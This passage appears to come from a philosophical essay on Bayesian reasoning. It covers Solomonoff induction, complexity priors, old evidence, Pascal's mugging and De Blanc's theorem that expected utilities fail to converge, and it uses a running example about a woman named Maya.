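In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed basing a hypothesis's prior on its length when written as a computer program. In this approach, now called Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis is a program that assigns a probability to everything a person might observe. Its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits (0s and 1s) in the shortest program that specifies it. A short program can print a string of a million 1s, but printing a record of a million coin tosses almost always takes a program about as long as the record.

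Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a hypothesis with description length K the prior

P(H) = 2^−K

so each extra bit halves it. To see where the formula comes from, imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for every bit. The chance of producing one particular 20-bit program is 2⁻²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Hutter uses a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. The same tosses can then never spell out two programs, and the priors add up to no more than 1. Maya couldn't give equal shares of her reserve to infinitely many unseen explanations, but she could give them shares that shrink like these.

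The list contains every hypothesis that a computer program can express, including those nobody has named. An ideal reasoner using it in 1900 would already have had a small credence in general relativity. Observations could surprise her, but she would never have to add a computable hypothesis to her list, and she could learn by conditionalization alone.

The prior has other advantages. Spreading credence evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens gives zero probability to "all ravens are black", just as it did to the exactly fair coin. The complexity prior gives that hypothesis a probability above zero, because "always black" is a short program. The prior also leads to good predictions in the long run. If a 20-bit program generates an infinite sequence, the probabilities that the reasoner gives to wrong continuations, added up over every step, total less than 14, so she can't keep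 making serious mistakes forever. And the prior depends less than an even split does on how a person groups the possibilities. Someone who divides her credence equally among Jan's possible political positions gets a different answer when she learns that there are two kinds of liberal. Hutter shows that simple regroupings change the complexity prior only by a constant factor.

An everyday hypothesis usually corresponds to many programs. "A thief took the parcel," for example, is true in many detailed histories of Maya's street, each with its own program. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call such claims partial hypotheses. The prior of a partial hypothesis is the sum of the priors of all the programs that make it true, and Maya can't compute that sum.

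### Limits of the complexity prior

Nobody can build the ideal reasoner, because no program can calculate description lengths in general. Someone who finds a shorter program for a hypothesis can lower her estimate of its description length, but she usually can't tell whether a still shorter program exists.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument in 1963 that goes deeper. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents a simple version:

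1. Take any computer program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s by giving a probability to each possible next digit.
2. Run it on the digits so far, and choose as the next digit one to which it gave a probability of at most one half.
3. Repeat this forever.

For any predictor of binary digits that can run on a computer, a second program can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting a digit to which it gives no more than an even chance. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never learns it, however much data it receives.

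The mathematician Leonid Levin enlarged the class of hypotheses to include programs that may stop making predictions, which lets a computer approximate the prior probability of any sequence from below. But a prediction requires dividing one such probability by another, and Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate all the quotients from below. A computer can still produce estimates that converge on the right answer, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, and nobody can tell when an estimate is close enough.

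Description length also depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, description lengths can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can translate programs written in the other. Hutter counts a difference of 100 bits as reasonable. But 100 bits change a prior by a factor of about 10³⁰, enough to reduce one in a thousand to less than one in a trillion trillion. Sterkenburg also points out that if someone fixes the hypothesis first and then picks the languages, the difference "can be literally anything".

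Hutter replies that people should measure description length relative to everything they already know. With enough background knowledge, reasonable languages lead to similar predictions. This works best for questions that the background knowledge covers well, and helps less with the stranger's unheard-of powers. Neth (2023), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds a further difficulty. Defenders answer the worry about languages by saying that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, and the worry about computability by pointing to computable approximations. But the approximations don't always converge, so the two answers conflict.

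The theory also gives zero weight to anything outside its class. If some physical process follows a law that no program can express, the ideal reasoner permanently assigns that law zero credence. Hutter thinks this matters little, since nobody has found such a process, and he proves that even in an uncomputable world the theory predicts nearly as well as any computable mixture of hypotheses. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions" as statisticians. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) mention imprecise probabilities as an option for reasoners who doubt that their class contains the truth.

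Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the theory's success. The theory's long-run guarantee holds because every hypothesis in the class gets positive weight, and other ways of spreading the weight would give a similar guarantee. If so, the mathematics supports including as many hypotheses as possible, which is close to Cromwell's rule, but gives much weaker support for assigning a 20-bit hypothesis a prior of 2⁻²⁰ in particular.

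### A prior for a hypothesis thought of late

Maya can still borrow the idea. Like the food inspector with her contaminated test strips, she can give a late hypothesis a retroactive prior and then apply the evidence she already has. Unlike the inspector, she sets the prior by the hypothesis's length instead of giving it an equal share.

Suppose she has noted on each of 25 nights whether the light in the flat opposite was on at midnight, and had assumed it was as random as a fair coin. Then it occurs to her that the tenant may be a nurse who works night shifts on a repeating rota. Suppose it takes 20 bits to add a particular rota to what she already knows about lamps and tenants, and that this rota fits all 25 nights.

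1. The rota's prior is 2⁻²⁰, so its prior odds against the coin model are about 1 to a million.
2. The rota makes the record certain. The coin model gives each night a probability of one half, and so gives the whole record 2⁻²⁵. The likelihood ratio is 2²⁵, or about 34 million.
3. The posterior odds are 2⁻²⁰ × 2²⁵ = 2⁵, or 32 to 1.

If she has no other hypotheses, her credence in the rota should now be about 0.97.

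*Don't choose theories* (2017) argues that the only way to solve the problem is to redo every earlier calculation with the new theory included. Maya can do this for one lamp and two hypotheses, but no one could do it for a new theory of gravity and every observation ever made. There is also no known way to estimate the error in a probability calculated from an incomplete list of hypotheses.

Her estimate of 20 bits may also be wrong. If she guesses that the rota needs 50 bits and then finds a way to describe it in 20, its prior rises by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion, although she has observed nothing new. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), thinks a reasoner with limited computing power should expect such corrections. Suppose she gives a hypothesis a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence that favours it by 10¹⁰ to 1. Under conditionalization, her probability would rise to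 about 10⁻⁹⁰. Yudkowsky thinks she should instead ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks, and whether the hypothesis was ever as complex as she thought. This seems sensible, but he admits that it is not a Bayesian update and that he has not fully specified it.

### Evidence that was already known

The rota gained its support from a record that Maya already had. According to Glymour, whose doubts about new theories came up earlier, Bayesians can't account for support of this kind. Einstein argued for general relativity in 1915 from a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century before. Newton argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's laws. But if scientists are already certain of the evidence E, then P(E) = 1 and P(E given T) = 1, so for any theory T

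P(T given E) = P(T) × 1/1 = P(T)

and the evidence can't change anyone's credence. This is the problem of old evidence.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, divides the problem of old evidence into two. One problem is why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for general relativity now that the theory is familiar and the orbit no longer makes anyone more confident in it. Garber accepts that some version of a "what if" answer will solve this problem. On that answer, the orbit is evidence because it would have raised our credence in the theory if we hadn't known about the orbit. A prior that ignores the evidence, as Maya's 2⁻²⁰ does, is one way to make that answer precise.

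The other problem is to explain why Einstein's own confidence rose in 1915, even though he already knew about the orbit. Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned that his theory entailed the orbit. The usual Bayesian requirement of logical omniscience rules out such a discovery, because it assumes that a rational person already knows everything a theory entails. Garber thought the requirement absurd. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

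He considered two ways for a reasoner to handle the discovery that T entails E. She can keep her credence in "T entails E" below 1 until she finds a proof, and then conditionalize. Or she can set P(E given T) to 1 when she finds the proof and adjust her other credences until they are consistent again. The second way gives her very little guidance, because she can restore consistency whether she raises or lowers her credence in T.

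In Maya's case, the first way gives the same answer as the retroactive prior. Suppose she thinks of the rota before comparing it with her notes. If it is the true rota, it will match them. If the lamp is random, a rota chosen without looking at the notes has a 2⁻²⁵ chance of matching all 25 nights. The match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2²⁵, which again moves her odds from 1 in a million to 32 to 1.

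The two approaches differ when she works out the rota from her notes. She then knows in advance that it will match them, so discovering the match can't raise her credence. Garber says the evidence is already built into the credence she gives such a hypothesis when she first considers it, but he doesn't say what that credence should be. On the complexity approach it should be 32 to 1 straight away, however she came to think of the rota, as long as the rota still takes only 20 bits to describe.

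### Counting the data once

Anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits the data perfectly. The LessWrong wiki's article *problem of old evidence* describes a hypothetical Dr. Bad, whose theory of gravity is just a list of every observation of the planets. It fits as well as Einstein's theory, but the list makes it very long, and the extra length lowers its prior probability by exactly enough to cancel the gain from the extra fit.

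The lamp shows how this works.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Likelihood ratio against the coin | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rota that fits all 25 nights | 20 | 2²⁵ | 32 to 1 |
| A list of all 25 nights | 25 | 2²⁵ | 1 to 1 |
| A simpler rota that fits 15 nights and leaves 10 to chance | 12 | 2¹⁵ | 8 to 1 |
| The simpler rota plus a list of the other 10 nights | 22 | 2²⁵ | 8 to 1 |

Listing the ten stray nights multiplies the likelihood by 2¹⁰ and divides the prior by 2¹⁰. In practice, the product of the two falls slightly, because the program also needs a few bits to specify which nights the list covers.

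Maya would count the data twice if she let her notes influence the prior and then updated on them again. Suppose she finds a rota very plausible after reading her notes, and so sets her prior odds at 32 to 1. Multiplying by 2²⁵ for the 25 nights she watched the lamp would then give her odds of about a billion to one.

The length penalty doesn't catch every kind of cheating. Someone might claim to have found a deep pattern in the prime numbers when her program only tests each number for factors. That program is short, so the prior does not penalize it. The wiki article also gives the example of a newcomer to a forecasting website who says he would have predicted last year's events perfectly. The site can't measure his complexity in bits, so it gives him no points for those events.

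Most people can't measure their hypotheses in bits either, and have to judge what they would have thought in advance. In *good if make prior after data instead of before*, the blogger dynomight recommends doing this deliberately, using the example of whether aliens have visited Earth. He starts with a credence of 0.5 and judges that the evidence, strange reports and grainy videos but no clear photograph, is equally hard to explain either way. That leaves him at 0.5, which he finds absurd, so he divides each possibility in two.

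| | Prior | Fits the evidence? | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aliens, and people rarely imagine evidence | 0.41 | No | 0 |
| No aliens, and people often imagine evidence | 0.09 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Aliens who leave obvious traces | 0.49 | No | 0 |
| Aliens who allow only grainy videos | 0.01 | Yes | 0.1 |

Aliens still have a total prior of 0.5, but their posterior falls to 0.1. dynomight says he would never have thought of these categories without seeing the evidence. He uses the evidence only to choose the categories, and then asks how likely he would have considered each one before seeing it.

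A critic in the discussion of *good if make prior after data instead of before* objects that a bookmaker could exploit anyone who revises her model this way, and that a believer in aliens could choose other categories and reach the opposite conclusion. The critic prefers to use some of the data to find the categories and the rest to test them. dynomight replies that only a complete prior, stated in advance, would be ideal, and that nobody can write one down. He seems right that people have to refine their categories after seeing surprising data. But the result depends entirely on the 0.09 and the 0.01, and he chose both after seeing the data.

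This is a good reason to look for new evidence. *Why Can't We Hypothesize After the Fact?* argues that perfect judges of simplicity could safely invent hypotheses after seeing all the data, but that people are not such judges. Many hypotheses fit any set of observations, and most of them fail on the next observation. If Maya's rota correctly predicts ten more nights, it gains a likelihood ratio of 1,024 over the coin model, whether or not she counted its bits correctly. A comment on the essay adds that people form hypotheses by gradually altering an idea they already have, rather than drawing at random from all those that fit. This may lead them to overfit in ways that a length penalty would not predict.

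### Unfinished computation or a defective list

Using the retroactive prior assumes that a late hypothesis was in some sense available all along. Ben West defends a general version of this claim in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (August 2026). In his example, someone knows that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie they provide. A friend then points out that a campaign against beef may increase the total number of days animals spend on factory farms. The first person has learned no new fact, yet she may change her mind about the campaign. West says that she lacked only the computation that combines the two facts, and he describes unawareness as "ordinary logical non-omniscience". His diagnosis resembles Garber's account of Einstein.

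West models this on chess, where unlimited computation would reveal every consequence of a move. A beginner who takes a pawn and loses a piece had all the information he needed on the board. Similarly, Maya knew that she had neighbours and that neighbours sometimes take in parcels, so a few more minutes' thought might have led her to the helpful-neighbour hypothesis. On this account, the right credence for a late hypothesis is the one she would have calculated with more time, and a retroactive prior is more accurate the closer it comes to that credence.

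West is replying to DiGiovanni, who thinks that the outcomes people can conceive of are too coarse to give an action a definite expected value, and that each new consideration is a sign of how much else they have left out. West uses his own account to estimate how likely further thought is to reverse a decision, which bears on whether people should give precise probabilities at all.

Several points support DiGiovanni. The rules of chess settle in advance what can happen, and both players see the whole board. Two readers raised related points with West. Jim Buhler asked what would follow if a player couldn't see the opponent's pieces. Pedro Afonso noted that chess programs can rely on their rules of thumb because new positions resemble the games used to train them, whereas the future may not resemble the past. West replied that chess shows only that the method can work in practice. He also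 accepts that a person's best guess may be badly wrong if her information is poor.

Putnam's argument raises a more general difficulty for the view that unawareness is only unfinished computation. Any reasoner who follows a fixed program will fail to learn some computable pattern, no matter how long she thinks. West could reply that he is concerned with the consequences of what a person already knows, and not with every possible pattern. That is a fair defence of the beef example, but it helps less with a wholly new concept like the electron. A program that listed every possible theory would reach the electron eventually, but only after far more steps than any physicist could take, and its answer would still depend on the programming language.

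So West's account seems right about possibilities that a person could have assembled from what she knew, which probably include most surprises in ordinary life. For radically new concepts, the problem may still be a shortage of computation relative to an ideal list, but no one can use that list, so the account gives a real person very little to calculate.

### Short sentences with long descriptions

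Counting the words in a hypothesis can give the wrong estimate of its description length. "Thor is angry" explains a thunderstorm in three words, while a textbook on electromagnetism runs to hundreds of pages. But as Yudkowsky points out, a program that simulates Thor's mind would be much longer than one that simulates Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. The English sentence is short because the listener already knows what anger is and how people behave when they feel it, whereas a program would have to include that knowledge.

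Thor's defender could follow Hutter's suggestion and measure a program's length relative to what people already know. The world contains human minds, so a program that already describes them could produce Thor by altering one, which would save a great many bits. The program would still have to specify how a mind throws lightning and why the lightning behaves just as Maxwell's equations predict.

The stranger who wants Maya's wallet also tells a story that is short in words but long when written as a program. In Yudkowsky's version, he says that he runs our world as a computer simulation and will save an enormous number of lives in return for five dollars. The program might need to include the laws of his universe and the state of mind that led him to make the offer. Yudkowsky considers the reply that this takes more than 332 bits, which would put the prior below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But nobody has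 written the program, and if it took 300 bits, the prior would be four billion times higher, even though the difference of 32 bits is only what a computer ordinarily uses to store a four-letter word. The stranger can also name a far larger number of lives by adding a few symbols to his promise, so the payoff can grow much faster than the penalty for complexity.

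## When a tiny probability multiplies a vast payoff

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate 3↑↑↑↑3 people on a computer and kill them. The arrows are a notation for numbers far too large to write out in digits. Yudkowsky thought the threat had only a minute chance of being real, but multiplying that chance by the number of victims still gives an enormous expected loss. On that calculation, an expected-utility maximiser should pay.

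Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money. He was worried about artificial intelligence. A person would dismiss the stranger, but a program built to estimate complexities and multiply probabilities by utilities would act on the result, even if its programmers found it absurd. He had no satisfactory solution and invited philosophers to find one.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal refuses, but gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his promise, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the wallet's value. Pascal reasonably answers that he might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres, but his chance of getting 20,000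 is much lower, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, who can supply any finite amount of happiness. He asks how likely it is that he will keep any promise he makes that night, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. By giving a single number for every possible promise, he loses the defence that worked for the livres, and the mugger can choose the size of the reward afterwards. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger promises him 10¹⁸ of them:

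expected gain = 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal counts every happy day equally, however many he already has. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

### Finite and infinite rewards

Both stories adapt Pascal's wager, the real Pascal's argument for believing in God. In Pasternack's account in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, belief brings an infinite reward if God exists and a finite one if he doesn't. Without belief, every outcome is finite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite, so it makes no difference whether the probability that God exists is one half or one in a trillion.

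Critics can reply that other gods might offer the same infinite reward to followers of other faiths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. They add that a machine that produced infinite pleasure would do as well as a god. Half of infinity is still infinity, so every act with some chance of an infinite reward has the same expected utility, and the wager gives no reason to choose one over another.

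Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite", so this reply is unavailable. Suppose Maya thinks that paying the stranger has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of saving 10⁵⁰ lives and a slightly smaller chance, 0.999 × 10⁻³⁰, of causing as many deaths. The probabilities differ by only 10⁻³³, but the expected gain is still 10¹⁷ lives. Equal and opposite finite payoffs cancel only if their probabilities match exactly, and a complexity prior doesn't guarantee that they will.

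Pascal's wager would be more like Pascal's mugging under an arithmetic that distinguishes between infinite values. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives an eternity in heaven the value kω, where ω is an infinite number, so a chance p of getting there is worth pkω. Bets on two gods who offer the same reward are then equally valuable only if the gods are equally probable.

### How the payoff outruns the prior

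If the stranger promises to save N lives, a complexity prior brings the expected number of lives saved down to one or fewer only if his story is at least log₂ N bits long. For a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), that is about 332 bits, and his story might well be longer. But for a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), it would have to be about a googol bits long. As *Pascal’s Muggle* points out, that is a hundred billion billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

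Nobody knows how long the story is. Suppose everything in it except the number takes 1,000 bits to write, and the number takes 8 bits per character.

| Lives promised | Story length that would cancel the payoff | Bits to write the number | Prior | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 60 bits | 40 | 10⁻³¹³ | 10⁻²⁹⁵ |
| 10^100 (a googol) | 332 bits | 48 | 10⁻³¹⁵ | 10⁻²¹⁵ |
| 10^10^100 (a googolplex) | 3.3 googol bits | 72 | 10⁻³²³ | 10 to the power (googol − 323) |

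Maya can ignore the offers of 10¹⁸ and a googol lives. Turning a googol into a googolplex takes three more characters, which make the prior about 17 million times smaller but multiply the payoff by a number with roughly a googol digits. If the rest of the story took a trillion bits instead of 1,000, the expected number of lives in the bottom row would still be 10 to the power of nearly a googol.

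Only numbers with a simple pattern have such short descriptions. A typical 100-digit number takes about 332 bits to describe, so the prior shrinks roughly as fast as the payoff grows. The penalty fails for the rare huge numbers that a short rule can generate, and a mugger can pick one of those.

Yudkowsky complained in *Pascal's Muggle* that Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ was too small to make the point, because he would give a random person less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers. He thought a payoff must involve at least two exponentiations, as a googolplex does, to outweigh an exponential penalty. He is right about complexity priors, but Bostrom's example doesn't depend on any particular number, because the mugger names the reward only after hearing Pascal's credence. If Pascal had said 1 in 10³⁰, the mugger could have promised 10³² days.

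The prior depends on the length of a program but not on how much time or memory it needs. In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky considered penalising programs for time and memory too. That would stop the mugger, but he called it a hack and doubted that hypotheses needing more computation are less likely to be true. A rough simulation of one person's mind takes far less computing than a universe governed by quantum physics, and tiny lights on a painted backdrop take less than galaxies. Anyone who adopted the penalty would have to take the simulation and backdrop theories much more seriously.

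### Up-arrow notation

Yudkowsky's original threat involved a number much larger than a googolplex. He wrote it in a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. A single arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑5 is 3⁵, or 243. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation. The number on the right gives the height of a tower of powers, which one works out from the top down:

2↑↑3 = 2↑(2↑2) = 2⁴ = 16

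2↑↑4 = 2↑(2↑↑3) = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987

The next number in the series, 3↑↑4, has about 3.6 trillion digits, and 3↑↑5 is larger than a googolplex. Three arrows repeat the double-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑7,625,597,484,987, a tower of more than seven trillion threes. The number of people in the threat is 3↑↑↑↑3, which equals 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3).

A program of a few lines can apply these rules, and adding an arrow barely lengthens it. To show how little a small probability offsets such a large payoff, Yudkowsky imagined a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has characters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

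### The trouble without a mugger

Maya can't escape the problem by avoiding strangers. If she uses a complexity prior, she gives some credence to every hypothesis that a program can express, and some of those hypotheses link her most ordinary acts to the fate of enormous numbers of people.

This does no harm when she is only predicting what she will see. A hypothesis can give an observation a probability of at most 1, so longer hypotheses contribute less and less, and the total quickly converges. Utilities may have no such limit. Suppose the nth hypothesis in a series is 10n bits long and implies that ordering a replacement parcel will save 2↑↑n lives.

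| n | Prior | Lives saved | Prior × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 2⁻²⁰ | 4 | 0.000004 |
| 3 | 2⁻³⁰ | 16 | 0.00000001 |
| 4 | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 65,536 | 0.00000006 |
| 5 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2 to the power 65,536 | 2 to the power 65,486 |

After four hypotheses, the total is about 0.002 lives and seems to have converged. The fifth then adds a number with almost 20,000 digits, and the sixth makes the fifth negligible. Other hypotheses imply equally huge losses, so the running total can swing between gains and losses as she adds more. The expected utilities of ordering the parcel and of waiting are then both undefined, so she can't compare them.

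The St Petersburg game raises a similar problem. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units of utility if that takes n tosses. The chance of needing n tosses is 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible length adds exactly 1 to the expected utility, and the sum is infinite. According to *Evaluating the Infinite*, a 50% chance of playing the game then has the same expected value as playing it for certain. Many decision theorists have concluded that unbounded utilities are irrational. Others keep them and look for ways to rank such gambles without giving them numerical expected values. A person could refuse to play the game, but someone who combines a complexity prior with unbounded utility may face a sum like the game's whatever she does.

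### De Blanc's theorem

The series about the parcel is only an example, and one could hope that a careful choice of prior would avoid it. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a wide range of priors can't. He represents the world as a function that takes a number, standing for what the agent does, and returns a number, standing for what happens. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and knows their results. The theorem needs three assumptions:

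- **Open-mindedness.** The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the known results.
- **A computable floor.** Some program can calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities, even if no program can calculate the probabilities themselves.
- **Unbounded utility.** The size of the agent's utility, whether positive or negative, is always at least that of some computable function that has no bound.

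Any program that computes a function gives a computable lower bound on the function's complexity prior. If Maya has a 100-bit program for a function, the function's prior is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Under these assumptions, the sum of probability times utility over all the hypotheses does not converge for any input the agent has not yet tried. So if a program can compute the utility function, expected utilities converge exactly when the function is bounded.

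The proof uses a function that grows faster than any program can follow.

1. Number all the programs, and let B(n) be the largest output that any program up to number n gives on the untried input, ignoring programs that never finish. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers in computer science, which measure the most that programs of a given size can do before stopping.
2. No computable function can stay above B. If F did, someone could write a program that finds its own number, p, and outputs F(p). But B(p) is at least as large as that program's output, so F(p) is not above B(p) after all.
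3. Whenever a program sets a record, turn it into a hypothesis about the world. On the inputs the agent has tried, the hypothesis gives the known results. On the new input, it gives an outcome whose utility is at least as large in size as the record. It fits all the data, so the agent must give it a positive probability.
4. Because of the computable floor, some computable function limits how fast the probabilities of these hypotheses can shrink. B overtakes that function infinitely often. Each time it does, there is a hypothesis whose utility is at least 1 divided by its probability, so the product of the two is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms never settles.

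Changing the programming language or making the penalty for length steeper won't help, as long as a program can still calculate a floor for the prior. Even if the prior is halved a thousand times for each extra bit, for example, B still grows much faster than the prior shrinks.

### An alleged counterexample

In 2011, a post on the forum LessWrong, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, tried to construct an unbounded utility function with a finite expectation. Its author gave hypothesis number i a probability of 3/4ⁱ and arranged that no act could produce an outcome above 2ⁱ if that hypothesis were true. Utility was equal to the outcome, and so had no upper limit. But the expected utility of any act is at most

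3 × (2/4 + 4/16 + 8/64 + …) = 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3

The arithmetic is right, but the example breaks the assumption of open-mindedness, which requires De Blanc's agent to consider every computable function that fits her data. The post's author had instead chosen a convenient list. One reader showed this by defining a function that matches the fourth hypothesis on every input tried so far and differs from it everywhere else. Both functions fit the agent's data equally well, so a list that includes one must include the other, but the author's list had only the first. The author conceded the point.

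The failed example shows that unbounded utility alone isn't enough to stop expected utilities from converging. They can converge if the agent may give zero probability to hypotheses whose only merit is that nothing has ruled them out. One such hypothesis from the discussion is that the laws of physics hold at all times except on October 21, 2011. Most people would happily dismiss it, but giving it a credence of exactly zero goes against the spirit of Cromwell's rule.

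Another reader thought the theorem was easy to oversell because it assumes a computable floor. This assumption requires the agent to set a minimum probability for every program before she knows whether the program will ever produce an answer, and so before she can know how large a payoff it describes. I think this is the best assumption to challenge. A prior that fell fast enough as the payoff rose could make the sum converge, but it could have no computable floor. For similar reasons, LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* warns against reading de Blanc's result as proof that every agent with an unbounded utility function is inconsistent.

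### Repeated interaction

Real agents act more than once and learn as they go. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that alternates between acting and observing forever. Its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of observations, and it chooses a policy, a rule for picking each action based on everything so far.

The assumptions about probability are much the same, but utility must now be "computably unbounded from above". Roughly, this means that for any number, there is some initial sequence of observations from which a program can verify that the utility will exceed that number, whatever comes later. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

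Learning doesn't fix this, because some hypotheses agree with everything the agent has observed and then predict an enormous payoff. The past observations had probability 1 under these hypotheses, so conditionalization never lowers the hypotheses' probability. However much the agent observes, enough such hypotheses remain to keep the expected utility sum from converging.

De Blanc himself questioned the assumption that utility depends only on observations. He compared it to supposing that a person cares about her perceptions of her family and friends rather than about the people themselves. His theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about things it may never observe, though he thought a similar argument might work for some of them. He suggested three other ways out:

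- Consider fewer hypotheses, perhaps leaving out some computable environments.
- Use a utility function that no program can compute. His example is a utility equal to the description length of everything the agent observes, which has no upper limit but, he says, gives every policy a finite expected utility.
- Bound the utility function, which he thought might be the simplest approach.

Wyeth and Hutter reach a related restriction by a different argument. They generalise an ideal learning agent so that it can pursue goals other than a reward signal, and they prove that a best policy exists if its utility function is continuous. Continuity means, roughly, that events far enough in the future make an arbitrarily small difference to utility. Because their agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, a continuous utility function is always bounded.

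Finite expected utilities don't guarantee that a best policy exists. In one of their examples, the agent is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if that happens at step t. Utility never exceeds 1, so every expected utility is finite. But waiting one more step always earns slightly more, while waiting for ever earns nothing, so no policy is best.

### Which cases deserve the name

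By 2013 Yudkowsky regretted coining the term "Pascal's mugging". In *Pascal's Muggle* he complained that people had begun to use it for the feeling of being mugged that a high-stakes charitable appeal gives some of them, "regardless of whether it's supposed to have a low probability".

He had already objected to a similar misuse of Pascal's wager in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). His example is cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. One person says it might add a thousand years to someone's life, and another replies that this is a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky thinks the second speaker has reasoned that the payoff is large enough for the argument to work even if the probability were tiny, so the probability must be tiny. That doesn't follow. Yudkowsky gives cryonics a substantial chance of working.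 Many people would disagree, but their case has to rest on how brains store memories or how long cryonics companies last, because the size of the payoff isn't evidence for or against cryonics working.

Small probabilities are also common in everyday life. A comment on *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* tentatively puts the risk of an accident from crossing a road once without looking at about 8 in a million. Someone who crossed that way every day for 70 years would have nearly a 1 in 5 chance of an accident. Parents tell children to look both ways to guard against this risk, and people regard that as ordinary caution rather than a Pascal's mugging.

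Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term "Pascal's mugging" for payoffs larger than the known universe could hold. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and he thought stakes on that scale shouldn't cause the problem he had in mind. That is true if the problem is sums that fail to converge, but a payoff can dominate a decision without making any sum diverge. Bostrom's Pascal gave up his wallet for a promised 10¹⁸ days of life. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint in a quiet pub. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, so his victim can't dismiss him by refusing to believe in magic.

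Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that a high probability of disaster doesn't settle whether an appeal to prevent it is a mugging, because the chance of making a difference may still be tiny. In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to make it land the right way in exchange for a wallet. Hell has a probability of one half, but the offer is still a mugging, because the stranger almost certainly has no influence over the coin. Thornley thinks that people who work on AI safety have a much better chance of making a difference than the stranger does, so he doesn't count their work as a mugging.

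## What hearing a claim does to its probability

When a stranger offers to save a googolplex lives in return for Maya's wallet, he makes her aware of a hypothesis she had never considered. His claim is also some evidence that the hypothesis is true. Because she gets both at once, it is easy to attribute a change in her beliefs to the evidence when it really came from becoming aware of the hypothesis.

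### Awareness and evidence

The contractor's question about his costs had both effects on the buyer, who could ask herself why he had raised the subject. Franke and de Jager (2008), in *Now that you mention it*, describe a case in which the new idea isn't enough by itself. Farmer Pickles wants to bake a cake but has no eggs. His friend Bob asks whether he has thought of shortbread. A photograph in a cookbook could have given Pickles the same idea, but he would still have to look up whether shortbread needs eggs. He can infer from Bob's suggestion that it doesn't, because Bob is an expert baker and is trying to help.

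Maya can separate the two effects by imagining that she had read the stranger's hypothesis in a novel. Her prior is the credence she would then give to the next person she meets having such powers. Any change in that credence when the stranger makes the claim to her face comes from evidence. She can't reason about him as Pickles reasoned about Bob, because she has no reason to think a man who wants her wallet is well informed or helpful.

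Steele and Stefánsson objected to adding a separate learning step when a person has only thought of a new possibility. Their objection has little force here, because the stranger made a claim, and Maya can ask how likely he was to make it if it were true and if it were false.

### A limit on the evidence

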